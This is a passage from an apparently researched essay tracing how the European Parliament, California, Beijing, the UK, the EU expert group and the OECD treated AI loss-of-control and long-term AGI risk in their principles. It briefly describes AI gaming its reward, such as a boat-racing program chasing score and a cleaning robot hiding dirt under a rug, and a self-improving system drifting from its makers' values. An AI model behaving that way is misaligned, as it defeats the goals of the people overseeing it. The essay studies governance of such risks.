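| Axel Voss | Keep the part about AI surpassing human intellect; cut control and survival |
| Angel Dzhambazki | Ask for close monitoring instead of preparation, and put the danger "at some future point" |
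| Notis Marias | Say that AI could surpass human intellect "to some degree" |
| Mady Delvaux | Replace "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective" |

On 12 January 2017 the committee adopted an amended text with the votes of 17 of the 21 members present, according to Gènéthique's *European Parliament* (2017). The version it sent to the full Parliament, Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), cut the sentence down to a possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". This combines Delvaux's change of date with Voss's cut, which suggests a compromise. The full Parliament never voted on the longer version. It passed the resolution in February with the committee's sentence unchanged, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence*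 (2017).

Neither Voss nor the three members who wanted the sentence deleted gave a reason. But the three also proposed softening other parts of the preamble. Where Delvaux had warned that robots might take over much human work, they wrote that automation might not lead to job losses and could free people from monotonous labour. Schaake and van Miltenburg also proposed replacing a recital on faulty and hacked robots with one about developers accepting legal liability. Both new passages are in the final resolution almost word for word. The deletion therefore looks like part of a wider effort to make the preamble less alarming, and not necessarily a judgement about loss of control in particular.

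Some of the practical requests grew stronger as the explanation disappeared. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) called it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times", a demand missing from the general principles in Delvaux's first draft. It also asked the Commission and national governments to stimulate research into the possible long-term risks of AI, whereas the draft had asked only for short-term checks on research results. An annex told designers to build in kill switches and described the ability to undo a robot's actions as necessary for controlling it.

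The final text states that people should keep control but does not explain how they might lose it. The recital immediately after the shortened sentence calls for "human control and verification" in automated decision-making. Another member, Max Andersson, contributed that wording. It refers to a person checking decisions made by software, which is the milder of the two meanings of "human control" in AI principles.

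The Commission did not have to follow the resolution, but it had to give reasons if it refused. The EU's next sentence on long-term risk came from its expert group, which had first written a longer version.

### California and the Asilomar principles

In 2018 California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers, lawyers and philosophers had agreed at a conference in California in January 2017. It copied all 23 into a resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), rather than writing its own. The resolution contains more about loss of control than anything else a government body endorsed in these years.

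The principles come in three groups. The first is about research and includes a call for teams to cooperate so that none cuts corners on safety. The second, on ethics and values, covers privacy, shared prosperity and human dignity, much like other AI principles. It also includes a principle on value alignment, which says that designers of highly autonomous systems should make sure the systems' goals and behaviour "align with human values throughout their operation". A developer who followed it would have had to ask whether a boat-racing program was pursuing the right goal. The principle headed "Human Control" is narrower than it sounds, since it says only that people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI.

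The third group is on longer-term issues and has five principles:

- Since experts disagree, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's capabilities.
- Advanced AI could be a profound change in the history of life on Earth, and deserves care and resources to match.
- People must plan for the risks of AI, especially "catastrophic or existential risks", and reduce them in proportion to their expected impact.
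- Systems that can improve or copy themselves, in a way that could make them rapidly better or more numerous, need "strict safety and control measures".
- Developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and not for one state or organisation.

The third of these directly counters the White House's reasoning. Expected impact is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, so a very large harm can justify considerable effort even if it is unlikely. A one percent chance of a disaster that kills a million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths. Under this principle, officials could not set a risk aside merely because it was speculative, but they could still argue that it was too unlikely or that there was nothing useful to do yet.

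The California legislature expressed support for the 23 Asilomar AI Principles as "guiding values" for developing AI and for public policy, and directed a clerk to send out copies. It assigned no tasks to agencies and provided no money for research. The sponsor, Assembly member Kevin Kiley, told Techwire that AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area", and recommended the principles by naming their supporters, among them Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple. The Senate passed the resolution unanimously, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The vote is poor evidence that legislators had thought about self-improving machines, because the resolution required almost nothing and the principles had prominent supporters.

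Five years later, an Assembly member introduced a resolution that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "virtually identical" to the earlier one. ChatGPT was in wide use by then, and the committee's staff thought the principles were as relevant as ever. Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) records that the Assembly passed the resolution by 74 votes to none on 14 August 2023 and that the Senate referred it to a committee on 23 August, but it went no further.

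On that same 23 August, the California Legislature finished passing a different AI resolution, *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023), which endorsed the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The Blueprint's five principles are safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. None of the five headings concerns advanced AI or self-improvement. In 2023 the legislature endorsed the list without the long-term principles, though the dates don't prove that senators preferred it to the other. By then, academics in Europe had merged the Asilomar text with other lists into five broad principles, which the EU's expert group used.

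### Beijing's clause on superintelligence and Britain's on unaligned AGI

The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 were a semi-official document. According to Packt Hub, China's science ministry and the Beijing city government back the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which released the principles. Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles* reports that universities and the technology companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed them. The last of the 15 principles encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of AGI and superintelligence, and suggests considering "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature (Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, 2019). The clause does not specify the risks, so a reader could take it to mean loss of control, mass unemployment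 or something else.

The lead drafter was Zeng Yi, who had led the 2018 comparison of AI principles. He therefore knew that such texts usually omitted AGI and how the Asilomar principles had handled it, so, unusually for a drafter, his choice to include it or leave it out must have been deliberate. Zeng told Xinhua that the Beijing principles showed a willingness to open a dialogue with other countries (*Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation*, 2019).

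The following month, a Chinese government expert committee issued national governance principles that appear to borrow from the clause. The eighth principle, "agile governance" in DigiChina's *Translation*, calls for continued research on the potential risks of more advanced AI, so that AI always develops in a way that benefits society. Both texts pair continued research on potential risks with AI that is always beneficial, but the national committee left out the terms AGI and superintelligence.

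In its *National AI Strategy* (2021), the UK government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would bring to the country and the world. By using the term "non-aligned", the government attributed the danger to the system's goals, which neither the White House nor the European Parliament had done. But it did not describe what such a system might do, or mention people losing control of it.

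Ministers did assign some work, unlike California's legislators. The Office for AI, a small unit shared by two ministries, was to coordinate a cross-government assessment of long-term risks, starting with whether the government had enough technical expertise. Ministers also promised to monitor progress in AI more closely, and said they would work with the security services to treat both narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue.

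The passage is easy to miss in a plan whose stated aim was to make Britain "a global AI superpower". The contents list in the UK government's printed version puts the section on long-term risk on page 60, just before the next steps. Two years later, the British government held an international summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of advanced AI.

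## The EU expert group's guidelines: a passage on long-term risk written and cut

In June 2018, sixteen months after the European Parliament passed its shortened sentence on AI that could surpass human intellect, the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG). The Commission gave the 52 members nine months to write ethics guidelines for AI, and asked for a second report, on policy and investment, soon afterwards. The group published a draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018 and the final text on 8 April 2019. The draft had a short section on long-term risks, with a footnote explaining how an AI that kept improving itself might stop sharing its makers' values. The final text has only a paragraph of that section, without the explanation.

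Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, later described its work in her own name in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). She reports that the members came from 28 countries and included philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists, company staff and people from consumer groups and trade unions. The computer scientists and ethicists understood even the word "bias" differently. The group was also unusually large, whereas another Commission expert group with nine months to work had only nine members.

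### Five principles from medical ethics

At the first meeting, a representative of the Commission's standing ethics group presented the group's March statement on AI and robotics. But the HLEG relied mainly on AI4People for its list of principles. That project began in February 2018 under the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi.

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, decided against writing yet another list from scratch. They took six existing ones: the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, the general principles of the engineers' association IEEE, the standing ethics group's statement, five principles from a House of Lords committee, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, academics and civil society groups. Together these yielded 47 principles. Floridi and colleagues compared them with four that medical ethicists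 already used:

- **Beneficence:** do good.
- **Non-maleficence:** do no harm.
- **Autonomy:** respect people's right to make their own choices.
- **Justice:** treat people fairly.

The four principles of bioethics fitted AI "surprisingly well", but Floridi and colleagues added a fifth, explicability, which means that people should be able to understand how a system works and hold someone accountable for it.

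They chose medical ethics because they thought it was the branch of applied ethics most like digital ethics. The comparison works for many of the harms AI can do. A hospital that uses AI, like a doctor, can injure patients, ignore their wishes or treat some worse than others. But medical ethicists never had to consider a treatment that might resist being stopped or develop into something with a different purpose. A warning about what AI could become therefore had no obvious place among the four principles except as one more kind of harm.

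One such warning is the Asilomar principle headed "capability caution", which advises against strong assumptions about AI's upper limits. It was a separate principle in the Asilomar text, but *AI4People* made it part of a heading, "Non-maleficence: Privacy, Security and 'Capability Caution'".

The High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) adopted the five principles three weeks after *AI4People* came out, but without the phrase. The HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) has a full page on doing no harm. It covers discrimination, manipulation, political polarisation, the protection of children and disabled people, and even the mining of minerals for batteries, but includes nothing on the limits of AI's capabilities.

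The group favoured this kind of merging because it believed in "the benefits of convergence", which allowed it to recognise "most of the principles" that others had proposed while making their purpose clearer. "Most" is accurate, because summarising several sources tends to preserve the ideas they share. A warning that comes chiefly from one source can drop out within two rounds of summarising, without anyone arguing against it.

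The drafters almost certainly borrowed from *AI4People*. They cited it repeatedly and credited it with proposing and justifying the five principles. Floridi, Virginia Dignum, Raja Chatila and Francesca Rossi co-wrote *AI4People* and also sat on the HLEG.

Floridi and colleagues did write about losing control, but mainly of the passive kind, in which people delegate so many tasks to AI that they can no longer monitor the results or correct mistakes. They worried that the harm would build up as people delegated more. They also worried that a society frightened of AI might use too little of it, as they thought had happened with genetically modified crops. Someone with that worry has a reason to keep speculative dangers out of official guidelines, although Floridi and colleagues did not use it to argue against discussing AGI.

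### The label "trustworthy AI"

In its 2018 strategy, the Commission called for "ethical, secure and cutting-edge" AI made in Europe. The HLEG replaced this with "Trustworthy AI", which it called its "north star". In the draft, trustworthy AI had two components: an ethical purpose, which included respect for rights and the law, and technical robustness, which was needed because even well-intentioned people can do harm with a system that works badly.

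The final text calls for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. According to Smuha, the group separated law from ethics because many people who commented on the draft thought it had confused them. Some suspected "ethics washing", in which a company signs up to voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. The group asked a small team of its lawyers to find and correct passages that confused the two.

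The label also had an openly commercial purpose. The drafters expected trust to speed up the adoption of AI, and hoped that ethics would help Europe "develop a unique brand of AI". Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented the European University Association on the HLEG, attacked this idea as soon as the final text came out. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", since only people can be trustworthy, and argued that the phrase was really about developing future markets.

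Metzinger was more sympathetic two years later, in an interview with the German university magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021). He said Europe had already lost parts of the technology race to the United States and China, so the plan was to sell technology that people could trust ethically if they couldn't trust the American and Chinese kind. He thought the basic European idea was exactly right.

Commenters on the draft had also objected that trust is something between people. In response, the group added a paragraph explaining that trustworthiness applies to everyone involved in making and using a system as well as to the system. It also widened the aim of "Trustworthy AI made in Europe", because commenters wanted the guidelines to cover any AI used in Europe, wherever it was made.

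A label meant to help people adopt AI focuses attention on the products they might adopt. Customers deciding whether to trust a medical scanner want to know whether it is accurate, treats people fairly and protects their privacy, and have no reason to ask about a self-improving system that nobody has built. The long-term section therefore fit poorly with the rest of the draft even before anyone objected to its content.

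### What the draft said about the long term

The section on long-term risk came last in a list of five "critical concerns" in the draft's first chapter. The other four were identifying people without their consent, AI that passes as human, governments that score their citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The group told readers that its members disagreed about the whole list. It added a second warning only to the long-term section, which it called "highly controversial", and asked the public for comments.

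The argument was about risk. The drafters conceded that the scenarios they had in mind were speculative, and that their probability might be very low from the perspective of 2018. But the harm could be very high, so they wanted people to keep the scenarios in view and to invest resources in finding out more about them. They gave three examples, each with its own footnote:

- **Artificial consciousness.** If machines could have experiences, people might create a great deal of suffering, and might have to grant some systems rights.
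- **Artificial moral agents.** A system that formed its own moral judgements and acted on them could make it hard to keep responsibility in human hands.
- **Self-improving AGI.** A system that built its own successors might lose its alignment with human values.

These three have little in common except that they all seemed far off. The first is largely about harm to machines, the second is about who is responsible for a decision, and only the third describes how people could lose control of AI.

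The drafters explained that route further in footnote 20. They imagined an AGI that could develop another AGI, possibly more powerful than itself, without supervision. Such a system might lose alignment with human values "even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nobody could be sure that the original goals would survive such a complex process.

Even a small chance of failure adds up over many generations. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation has a 99 percent chance of passing on its goals intact, and that a lost goal never returns. The chance that the goals survive n generations is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90 percent for ten generations but only about 37 percent for a hundred. A system could improve these odds by checking its successors carefully, or worsen them by making larger changes each time. The drafters gave no numbers, and their point in the footnote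 was that nobody knew how to guarantee that the goals would survive.

The HLEG's draft went further than White House officials had in 2016, when they wrote about self-improving machines but not about the machines' goals. The draft considered a case in which designers did everything right at the start and still ended up with a system that had goals they had not intended. It did not say whether people could still correct or switch off such a system.

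Another footnote exposes a weakness in the reasoning about probability. It describes "black swans", events so rare that scientists cannot calculate how likely they are. If self-improving AGI is such an event, nobody can multiply its probability by its harm to decide how much effort it deserves. The Niskanen Center had used a similar point to urge the White House to show restraint. The HLEG's drafters concluded instead that somebody should pay for research to reduce the uncertainty. That is reasonable, since a risk that nobody can estimate could still be large, but a finance ministry could not use it to decide how much to spend.

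### Did engineers "precisely specify" AI's targets?

The section began with the claim that all current AI needs trained scientists and engineers "to precisely specify its targets". This made alignment a future problem. If engineers could already tell systems exactly what to do, the problem would arise only when systems began to rewrite themselves.

OpenAI had published a counterexample two years earlier. Its boat-racing program had a precise target, the game's own score, but it was the wrong target. This kind of failure was also known outside specialist circles, since Nick Bostrom's published comments to the White House had covered it.

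The High-Level Expert Group on AI's own companion paper, *A definition of AI* (2018), also fits badly with the claim. Published on the same day as the draft, it states that machine learning helps with problems that "cannot be precisely specified", such as understanding speech. Nobody can write down rules that pick out every way of saying "seven". Engineers instead collect recordings, label each with the right answer, and train a system to make as few errors as possible on them. They can define the error measure exactly, but it only stands in for what they want, a system that understands people.

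The two documents are consistent if the sentence in the draft meant only what the group wrote elsewhere in the companion paper, that people give current systems their goals and the systems "do not define their own". That was a fair description of AI in 2018. But the word "precisely" in the draft suggests that the goal a system receives is also the one its makers had in mind.

The paper's main example is an AI that cleans floors. A camera takes a picture, the system decides whether the floor is dirty, and if so it switches on a vacuum cleaner. A version that learns would then take another picture to measure how well it had cleaned. But if it measures success by what the camera can see, it would score just as well by pushing the dirt under a rug. X had warned the White House about nearly the same robot in 2016.

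The HLEG used its robot to explain how systems perceive and learn, but did not consider that the robot might get its reward without doing its task. The group's paragraph on reinforcement learning described the reward signal but not what happens if the signal is wrong. The paper was long and detailed enough to cover known faults, since it gave separate paragraphs to biased data and to systems that nobody can explain.

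The draft comes closest to the problem in one sentence of its section on human oversight, which requires systems to "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". This is the problem that Bostrom had called scalable oversight. The HLEG stated the aim but did not suggest how a developer could achieve it.

### What survived in the final text

The group revised the whole document over the next three months. The changes that bear on control are these:

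| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice, explicability | Respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, explicability |
| Requirements | Ten | Seven |
| Position of the long-term section | First chapter, before the requirements | Last part, after the checklist |
| Examples of long-term risks | In the main text, with a footnote on each | In a single footnote |
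| How AGI might go wrong | Self-improvement could undo its alignment | No explanation |
| Proposed response | Invest resources in reducing uncertainty | Regular assessments |
| Sparse feedback | Systems must still behave as intended | No mention |

The surviving paragraph keeps the sentence about engineers precisely specifying AI's targets almost unchanged. It then says that people can imagine critical concerns in the longer term, and should keep them in mind because of unknown unknowns and black swans. The group moved the draft's three examples of these concerns from the main text to a footnote, and added superintelligence and "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society profoundly. It wrote that some people consider these long-term concerns, while many others think them unrealistic.

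The final guidelines therefore mentioned that some people worried about AGI but did not explain why. They also made a less demanding request. The drafters had wanted someone to invest resources, but the final text calls only for regular assessments and does not assign them to anybody. The group kept the section's misleading sentence about current systems, even though it removed the part that was right about a future danger.

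The group cut the sentence on sparse feedback and wrote instead that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance should be. This advice is sensible and applies to any system that people find hard to supervise, but it does not specify what a developer should test for.

Other provisions on control became more specific. The European Commission's web page on the final text, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), lists three ways to arrange human oversight: people can intervene in each decision (human in the loop), monitor the system as it runs (human on the loop), or decide whether and when to use it at all (human in command). The guidelines also require a fallback plan, and their checklist covers whether developers have provided a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely.

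As in the boat race, these provisions depend on a person being able to recognise bad behaviour and the system allowing that person to act. Footnote 20 and the sentence on feedback had begun to address cases in which people could not rely on these conditions, but both passages were cut.

### Who wanted the passage out

The best-known account blames industry. The journalists Klöver and Fanta interviewed Metzinger and other members for *No red lines*, an article published in English by the German organisation AlgorithmWatch. By their count, half of the 52 members came from industry, with 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM and three from lobbying associations. Only four members were experts in ethics.

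Metzinger's main complaint was about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out completely. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online shop Zalando, to propose some. They held workshops and suggested several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens and automatic face recognition. Metzinger said that industry members then pressed the group to remove the phrase from the whole document. The group removed both the phrase and the word "non-negotiable".

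Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, supported his account. She said that industry members had played down the risks of AI, and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had made sure the red lines disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

Klöver and Fanta give a different explanation for why the long-term section was cut. They report that Dignum and Floridi, both academics, threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. The article quotes neither academic, so their side is missing. The journalists also mention that Floridi had recently agreed to advise Google on ethics, but they offer no evidence that this affected his view of AGI.

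Dignum and Floridi had both co-authored *AI4People*, which has "capability caution" in one of its headings. That need not be a contradiction, because reporting that the Asilomar principles call for caution about AI's future limits is different from telling the public, in guidelines that carry one's own name, that self-improving AGI is a critical concern.

Klöver and Fanta wrongly wrote that the section had "disappeared completely", leaving only a hint in a footnote. A paragraph of it remains in the main text. They also quote the footnote as referring to what "some of us" think, which suggests a split within the group, but the published text has only "some". The article is a translation from German, so the quotation may have been put into German and then back into English.

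Smuha's account fits the journalists' report better than it fits the claim that industry cut the section, though she does not mention any threats or name any members. She writes that AGI and artificial moral agents caused more argument than any other subject, and that the members were still debating them in the last hour of their last meeting before they adopted the text. On the most disputed points, the dividing lines "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". Her examples are AGI and the principle of beneficence, which the group also dropped.

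She describes a narrower disagreement than Metzinger's account might suggest. Most members accepted that assessing long-term risks was important but disagreed about whether AGI and moral agents were such risks. This matches the final text, in which the group kept the general advice about the long term but moved the examples to a footnote, where it expressed doubt about them.

Neither Metzinger nor Smuha is neutral. Metzinger had worked on the section and lost the argument over it. The mathematician Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, says that he and Metzinger prepared some text for the guidelines towards the end of the process and that the group did not use it. Smuha had run the process for the Commission, which was criticized for giving industry so many seats, and she defends the outcome throughout her article. Her use of "often" also means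 that companies may have sided together in some disputes.

What the long-term section recommended is another reason to doubt that industry was the main cause. A ban on face recognition or citizen scoring would have cost companies sales, whereas the long-term section recommended only attention to, and research on, systems that none of them could sell. Companies might still have disliked it because talk of catastrophe could frighten customers or encourage regulation, but they had a much more direct interest in removing the red lines. Bergmann helped write the red lines, which also shows that company staff did not all agree.

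Critics of industry did not all agree with Metzinger about AGI. AlgorithmWatch published his complaints in 2019 but later took a different position. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written for AlgorithmWatch, says that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but that extreme positions about superintelligence get in the way of governing AI well.

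### Consensus and the public comments

Under the Commission's standard procedure, an expert group votes only if it cannot reach consensus, and the HLEG adopted its guidelines without a vote. Smuha presents this as a protection against industry, since no one group of members could impose its view on the rest. But the same rule also made a few determined opponents hard to ignore. The group had only four ethics experts, by Klöver and Fanta's count, so losing two well-known academics who worked on AI ethics would have been embarrassing.

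The consensus rule also protected the people who wanted to keep the section, because they could block its complete removal. A footnote saying that some people believe one thing and many another is a likely result when neither side can win. The rule would have hindered principles such as fairness and transparency less, because hardly anyone opposed them.

Any member could have declined to sign and published a dissent instead, but all 52 signed, including Metzinger, and nobody wrote a dissent. A statement on the first page says that members do not necessarily agree with every sentence, so a signature meant support for the document as a whole. Metzinger called the result a compromise he was "not proud" of, but also the best text on the subject in the world.

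The public consultation, which ran for six weeks and drew more than 500 comments, did not settle the matter. Smuha gives concerns about AGI and moral agents as the clearest case of conflicting advice. Respondents disagreed about whether the guidelines should include these concerns, how to describe them, and what to do about them. The split resembled the one inside the group, so each side could claim some public support.

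Smuha does not say how many comments fell on either side, so the comments can't show whether the group followed or defied public opinion when it wrote that "many" people thought the concerns unrealistic. They do show that some of the opposition came from outside the group. Commenters were also divided about the draft's tone, which some found too gloomy about AI and others too cheerful.

On other subjects, the commenters agreed and the group acted on their comments. For example, it added a section on trade-offs after several people asked what to do when two principles conflict. AGI was harder, because any change that pleased some commenters would have displeased others.

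### What the Commission took up

The Commission welcomed the final guidelines on the day they came out, in a communication that supported the seven requirements and encouraged everyone to apply them. The paragraph on long-term concerns was not among the requirements, but it had one other possible route into policy. In its second report, in June 2019, the HLEG asked the EU to explore binding rules on the guidelines' "critical concerns". That list formally still included the long term, but by then the entry named no specific danger that a rule could address.

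The checklist was meant to help developers put the seven requirements into practice. Organisations tested it between June and December 2019, and the group published a revised version as a web tool in July 2020. Earlier that year the Commission had published a white paper on AI, its first outline of possible legislation. In *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, two of the HLEG's philosophers, found the white paper disappointing. The article's introduction raised the question of whether the group's ethicists had been only a fig leaf.

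The label "trustworthy AI" spread much faster than the arguments behind it. In May 2019, a month after the HLEG finished its guidelines, the OECD used the term in its own principles, which 42 countries adopted.

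## The OECD Principles of 2019 and their revision in 2023 and 2024

In May 2018, a month before the European Commission set up the HLEG, the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to form its own expert group on AI. The group, known as AIGO, was to outline principles that would encourage people to trust and adopt AI. According to the OECD's background note to the finished text, it had more than 50 members and met four times: in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February 2019.

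Governments decided what to do with the experts' proposals. The OECD reviewed them and developed them into the final principles, according to *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* from the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre with two people in the expert group. The digital policy committee approved a draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, and ministers adopted it on 22 May. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both the expert group and the committee.

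The OECD's 36 members at the time adopted the principles, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). The 42 countries included the United States but not China, according to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*.

### What the OECD could have taken from the EU

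The OECD's five principles are "for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". The HLEG had put "trustworthy AI" in the title of its draft guidelines on 18 December 2018, between AIGO's second and third meetings. Two Commission officials sat in AIGO, so the OECD very probably took the label from the EU. In its press release announcing the principles, the OECD mentioned the HLEG's guidelines and said that the Commission backed the principles.

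The HLEG published its final text on 8 April 2019, more than three weeks after the OECD's committee had approved its own draft. Anything the OECD borrowed from the HLEG's published work before then must have come from the December version, which still had the section on long-term risks and the footnote on how a self-improving system might lose its makers' values. The OECD therefore used the label without the fuller warning, even though that warning was available.

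The OECD also used the label "trustworthy" without the HLEG's definition. It defined five terms, including "AI system" and "stakeholders", but not "trustworthy". According to *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post about the later revision, it also avoided the word "ethics" because ethics depend on values that differ between cultures. This made the principles easier for 42 governments to accept, but it also removed the context in which the HLEG had discussed artificial consciousness and self-improving machines.

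The preamble acknowledges that the nature of future AI applications and their implications "may be hard to foresee", but then says that trustworthiness is a key factor in the spread and adoption of AI. The HLEG had responded to similar uncertainty by calling for someone to fund research to reduce it, whereas the OECD treated it as a reason to build trust so that people would use AI.

### The five principles and the G20's copy

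On 8 and 9 June 2019, less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its text, the G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan. They attached a set of AI principles to their statement. A comparison of the two texts, principle by principle, shows how little the ministers changed:

| Principle | What the OECD called for in 2019 | Change in the G20 text |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Use of AI to benefit people and the planet | None |
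| Human-centred values and fairness | Respect for the law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" | American spelling |
| Transparency and explainability | Enough information for people to know they are dealing with AI, understand its results and challenge them | Punctuation |
| Robustness, security and safety | Systems that work properly without unreasonable safety risks, backed by record-keeping and risk management | None |
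| Accountability | Responsibility for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respecting the other four principles | None |

According to a footnote, the annex "draws from" the OECD's principles and recommendations, but several hundred words are identical. The G20 ministers left out the OECD's preamble and definitions. G20 (2019) "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the OECD's five recommendations to governments, on subjects such as research funding and job training. The ministers described the principles as non-binding in their statement.

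The G20's borrowing from the OECD is as clear as any in the history of AI principles, with long identical passages and an acknowledged source. The G20 principles do not mention loss of control because the ministers copied a text that did not mention it. Treating the two omissions as independent would therefore count one drafting decision twice.

China supported principles through the G20 that it had not signed at the OECD. That same month, its government expert committee called for continued research on the risks of more advanced AI, a call that the G20 text does not include.

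The OECD text came closest to addressing control with a safeguard it called "capacity for human determination", which it did not define. The Berkman Klein Center's summary gives the example of "enabling human intervention where necessary", which could cover anything from reconsidering a loan application to switching off a power plant. But the OECD placed the phrase under values and fairness, as a way to protect rights and democratic values. A reader would most naturally take it to mean that people should keep a say in important decisions, and would not think of a machine that resists being stopped.

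The safety principle had no provision for stopping a system either. The OECD mentioned retirement only in its definition of an AI system's life cycle, where it noted that the decision to retire a system "may occur at any point" during operation and monitoring. The OECD treated retirement as the operator's choice and assumed that a system would stop once the operator had decided to retire it.

Governments later applied the safety principle in a similar way. In a report to ministers on how its members had used the principles, OECD (2024) listed Canada's compulsory impact assessments for automated government decisions, Türkiye's work on a national data inventory, and laws on self-driving cars in six countries. These are sensible ways to follow the 2019 wording, but none would have led an official to ask whether a system was pursuing the right goal.

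### Who sat in AIGO

The OECD's participant list names 55 members. National delegations supplied 31, including people from Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which did not belong to the OECD. Two came from the European Commission, nine from advisory bodies for business, unions, civil society and engineers, and 13 were invited experts. Companies therefore had a much smaller share of the seats than in the HLEG, where they and their lobbying associations held half.

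At least two people belonged to both AIGO and the HLEG: Nozha Boujemaa, of the French research institute INRIA, and Robert Kroplewski, who represented Poland's digital minister. Boujemaa also helped lead AIGO's work on the AI life cycle. The best-known opponents in the HLEG's dispute over long-term risk were not in AIGO. The OECD's list does not include Metzinger, who had worked on the passage, or Floridi and Dignum, who reportedly threatened to resign over it. The OECD's drafters could therefore have heard about the dispute from colleagues, but these three were not there to repeat it.

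Several other members knew about control problems from their own work. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, had co-written the company's account of the boat race. Verity Harding helped run the ethics unit at DeepMind, where researchers also studied faulty goals. Marc Rotenberg led EPIC, the American privacy group behind the Public Voice coalition. In 2018 the coalition had called on institutions to terminate any AI system they could no longer control.

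So AIGO had members who could have explained goal misspecification or suggested a shutdown clause, but the membership list does not show whether any of them did. Clark may have raised the boat race example and found that nobody wanted it in a document about growth and human rights, or he may have spent the meetings on other subjects.

The trade unions published some of their demands after the first meeting. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by TUAC, the unions' advisory committee at the OECD, called for "human-in-command requirements". The committee's examples were a right to an explanation and a rule that robots and AI must never be "humanised", though the phrase sounds like a demand for control over machines. Three of its eight other points were about jobs, training and collective bargaining. The committee also wanted audits for bias and security risks, and compulsory testing of AI through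 simulations, which might have caught some faulty goals before a system went into use.

### What became of Japan's principle of controllability

In 2016, Japan had proposed a separate principle that people should be able to control AI systems, and it was well represented at the OECD. Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo and Susumu Hirano of Chuo University were members of AIGO. Kentaro Kotsuki, an official at the communications ministry that had made the proposal, contributed to the group's work. The other members had very likely heard of the idea, particularly since Japanese experts had presented their guidelines at an event with the OECD in 2017.

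The OECD's published history of the drafting does not explain why controllability did not become a heading. Its background notes describe meetings and approvals but not the proposals the experts rejected. According to the OECD's abstract, AIGO's own paper, *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, presents a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for its life cycle. The principle could have been dropped by the expert group, by the committee that turned the group's proposals into a draft, or before either considered it.

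One plausible explanation is that Japan did not press for a controllability principle. The Japanese government adopted its own Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019, the month the OECD's committee approved its draft, and those principles had no heading for controllability either. Japanese delegates would have had trouble insisting on a principle that their own government had not kept as a heading.

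The drafters may instead have thought they had already covered the subject under safety and "human determination". The OECD's 2024 report gives this some support. It lists Japan's research and development guidelines among national texts "largely aligned" with the OECD principles, without mentioning that the guidelines came first or that they include a principle of controllability, which the OECD principles lack. Whoever compiled the list evidently did not consider this difference important. But the report came five years later and may not reflect what the drafters thought in 2019.

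Japanese officials have since described the OECD principles as a success for Japan. In its guidelines for businesses, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications credits Japan with leading discussions at the G7, G20 and OECD, starting with its 2016 proposal for an international discussion of AI principles. At a forum in June 2025, Yoichi Iida, chair of the OECD's digital policy committee, also spoke of Japan's role in proposing the principles, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI*.

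### From "human-defined" to "explicit or implicit" objectives

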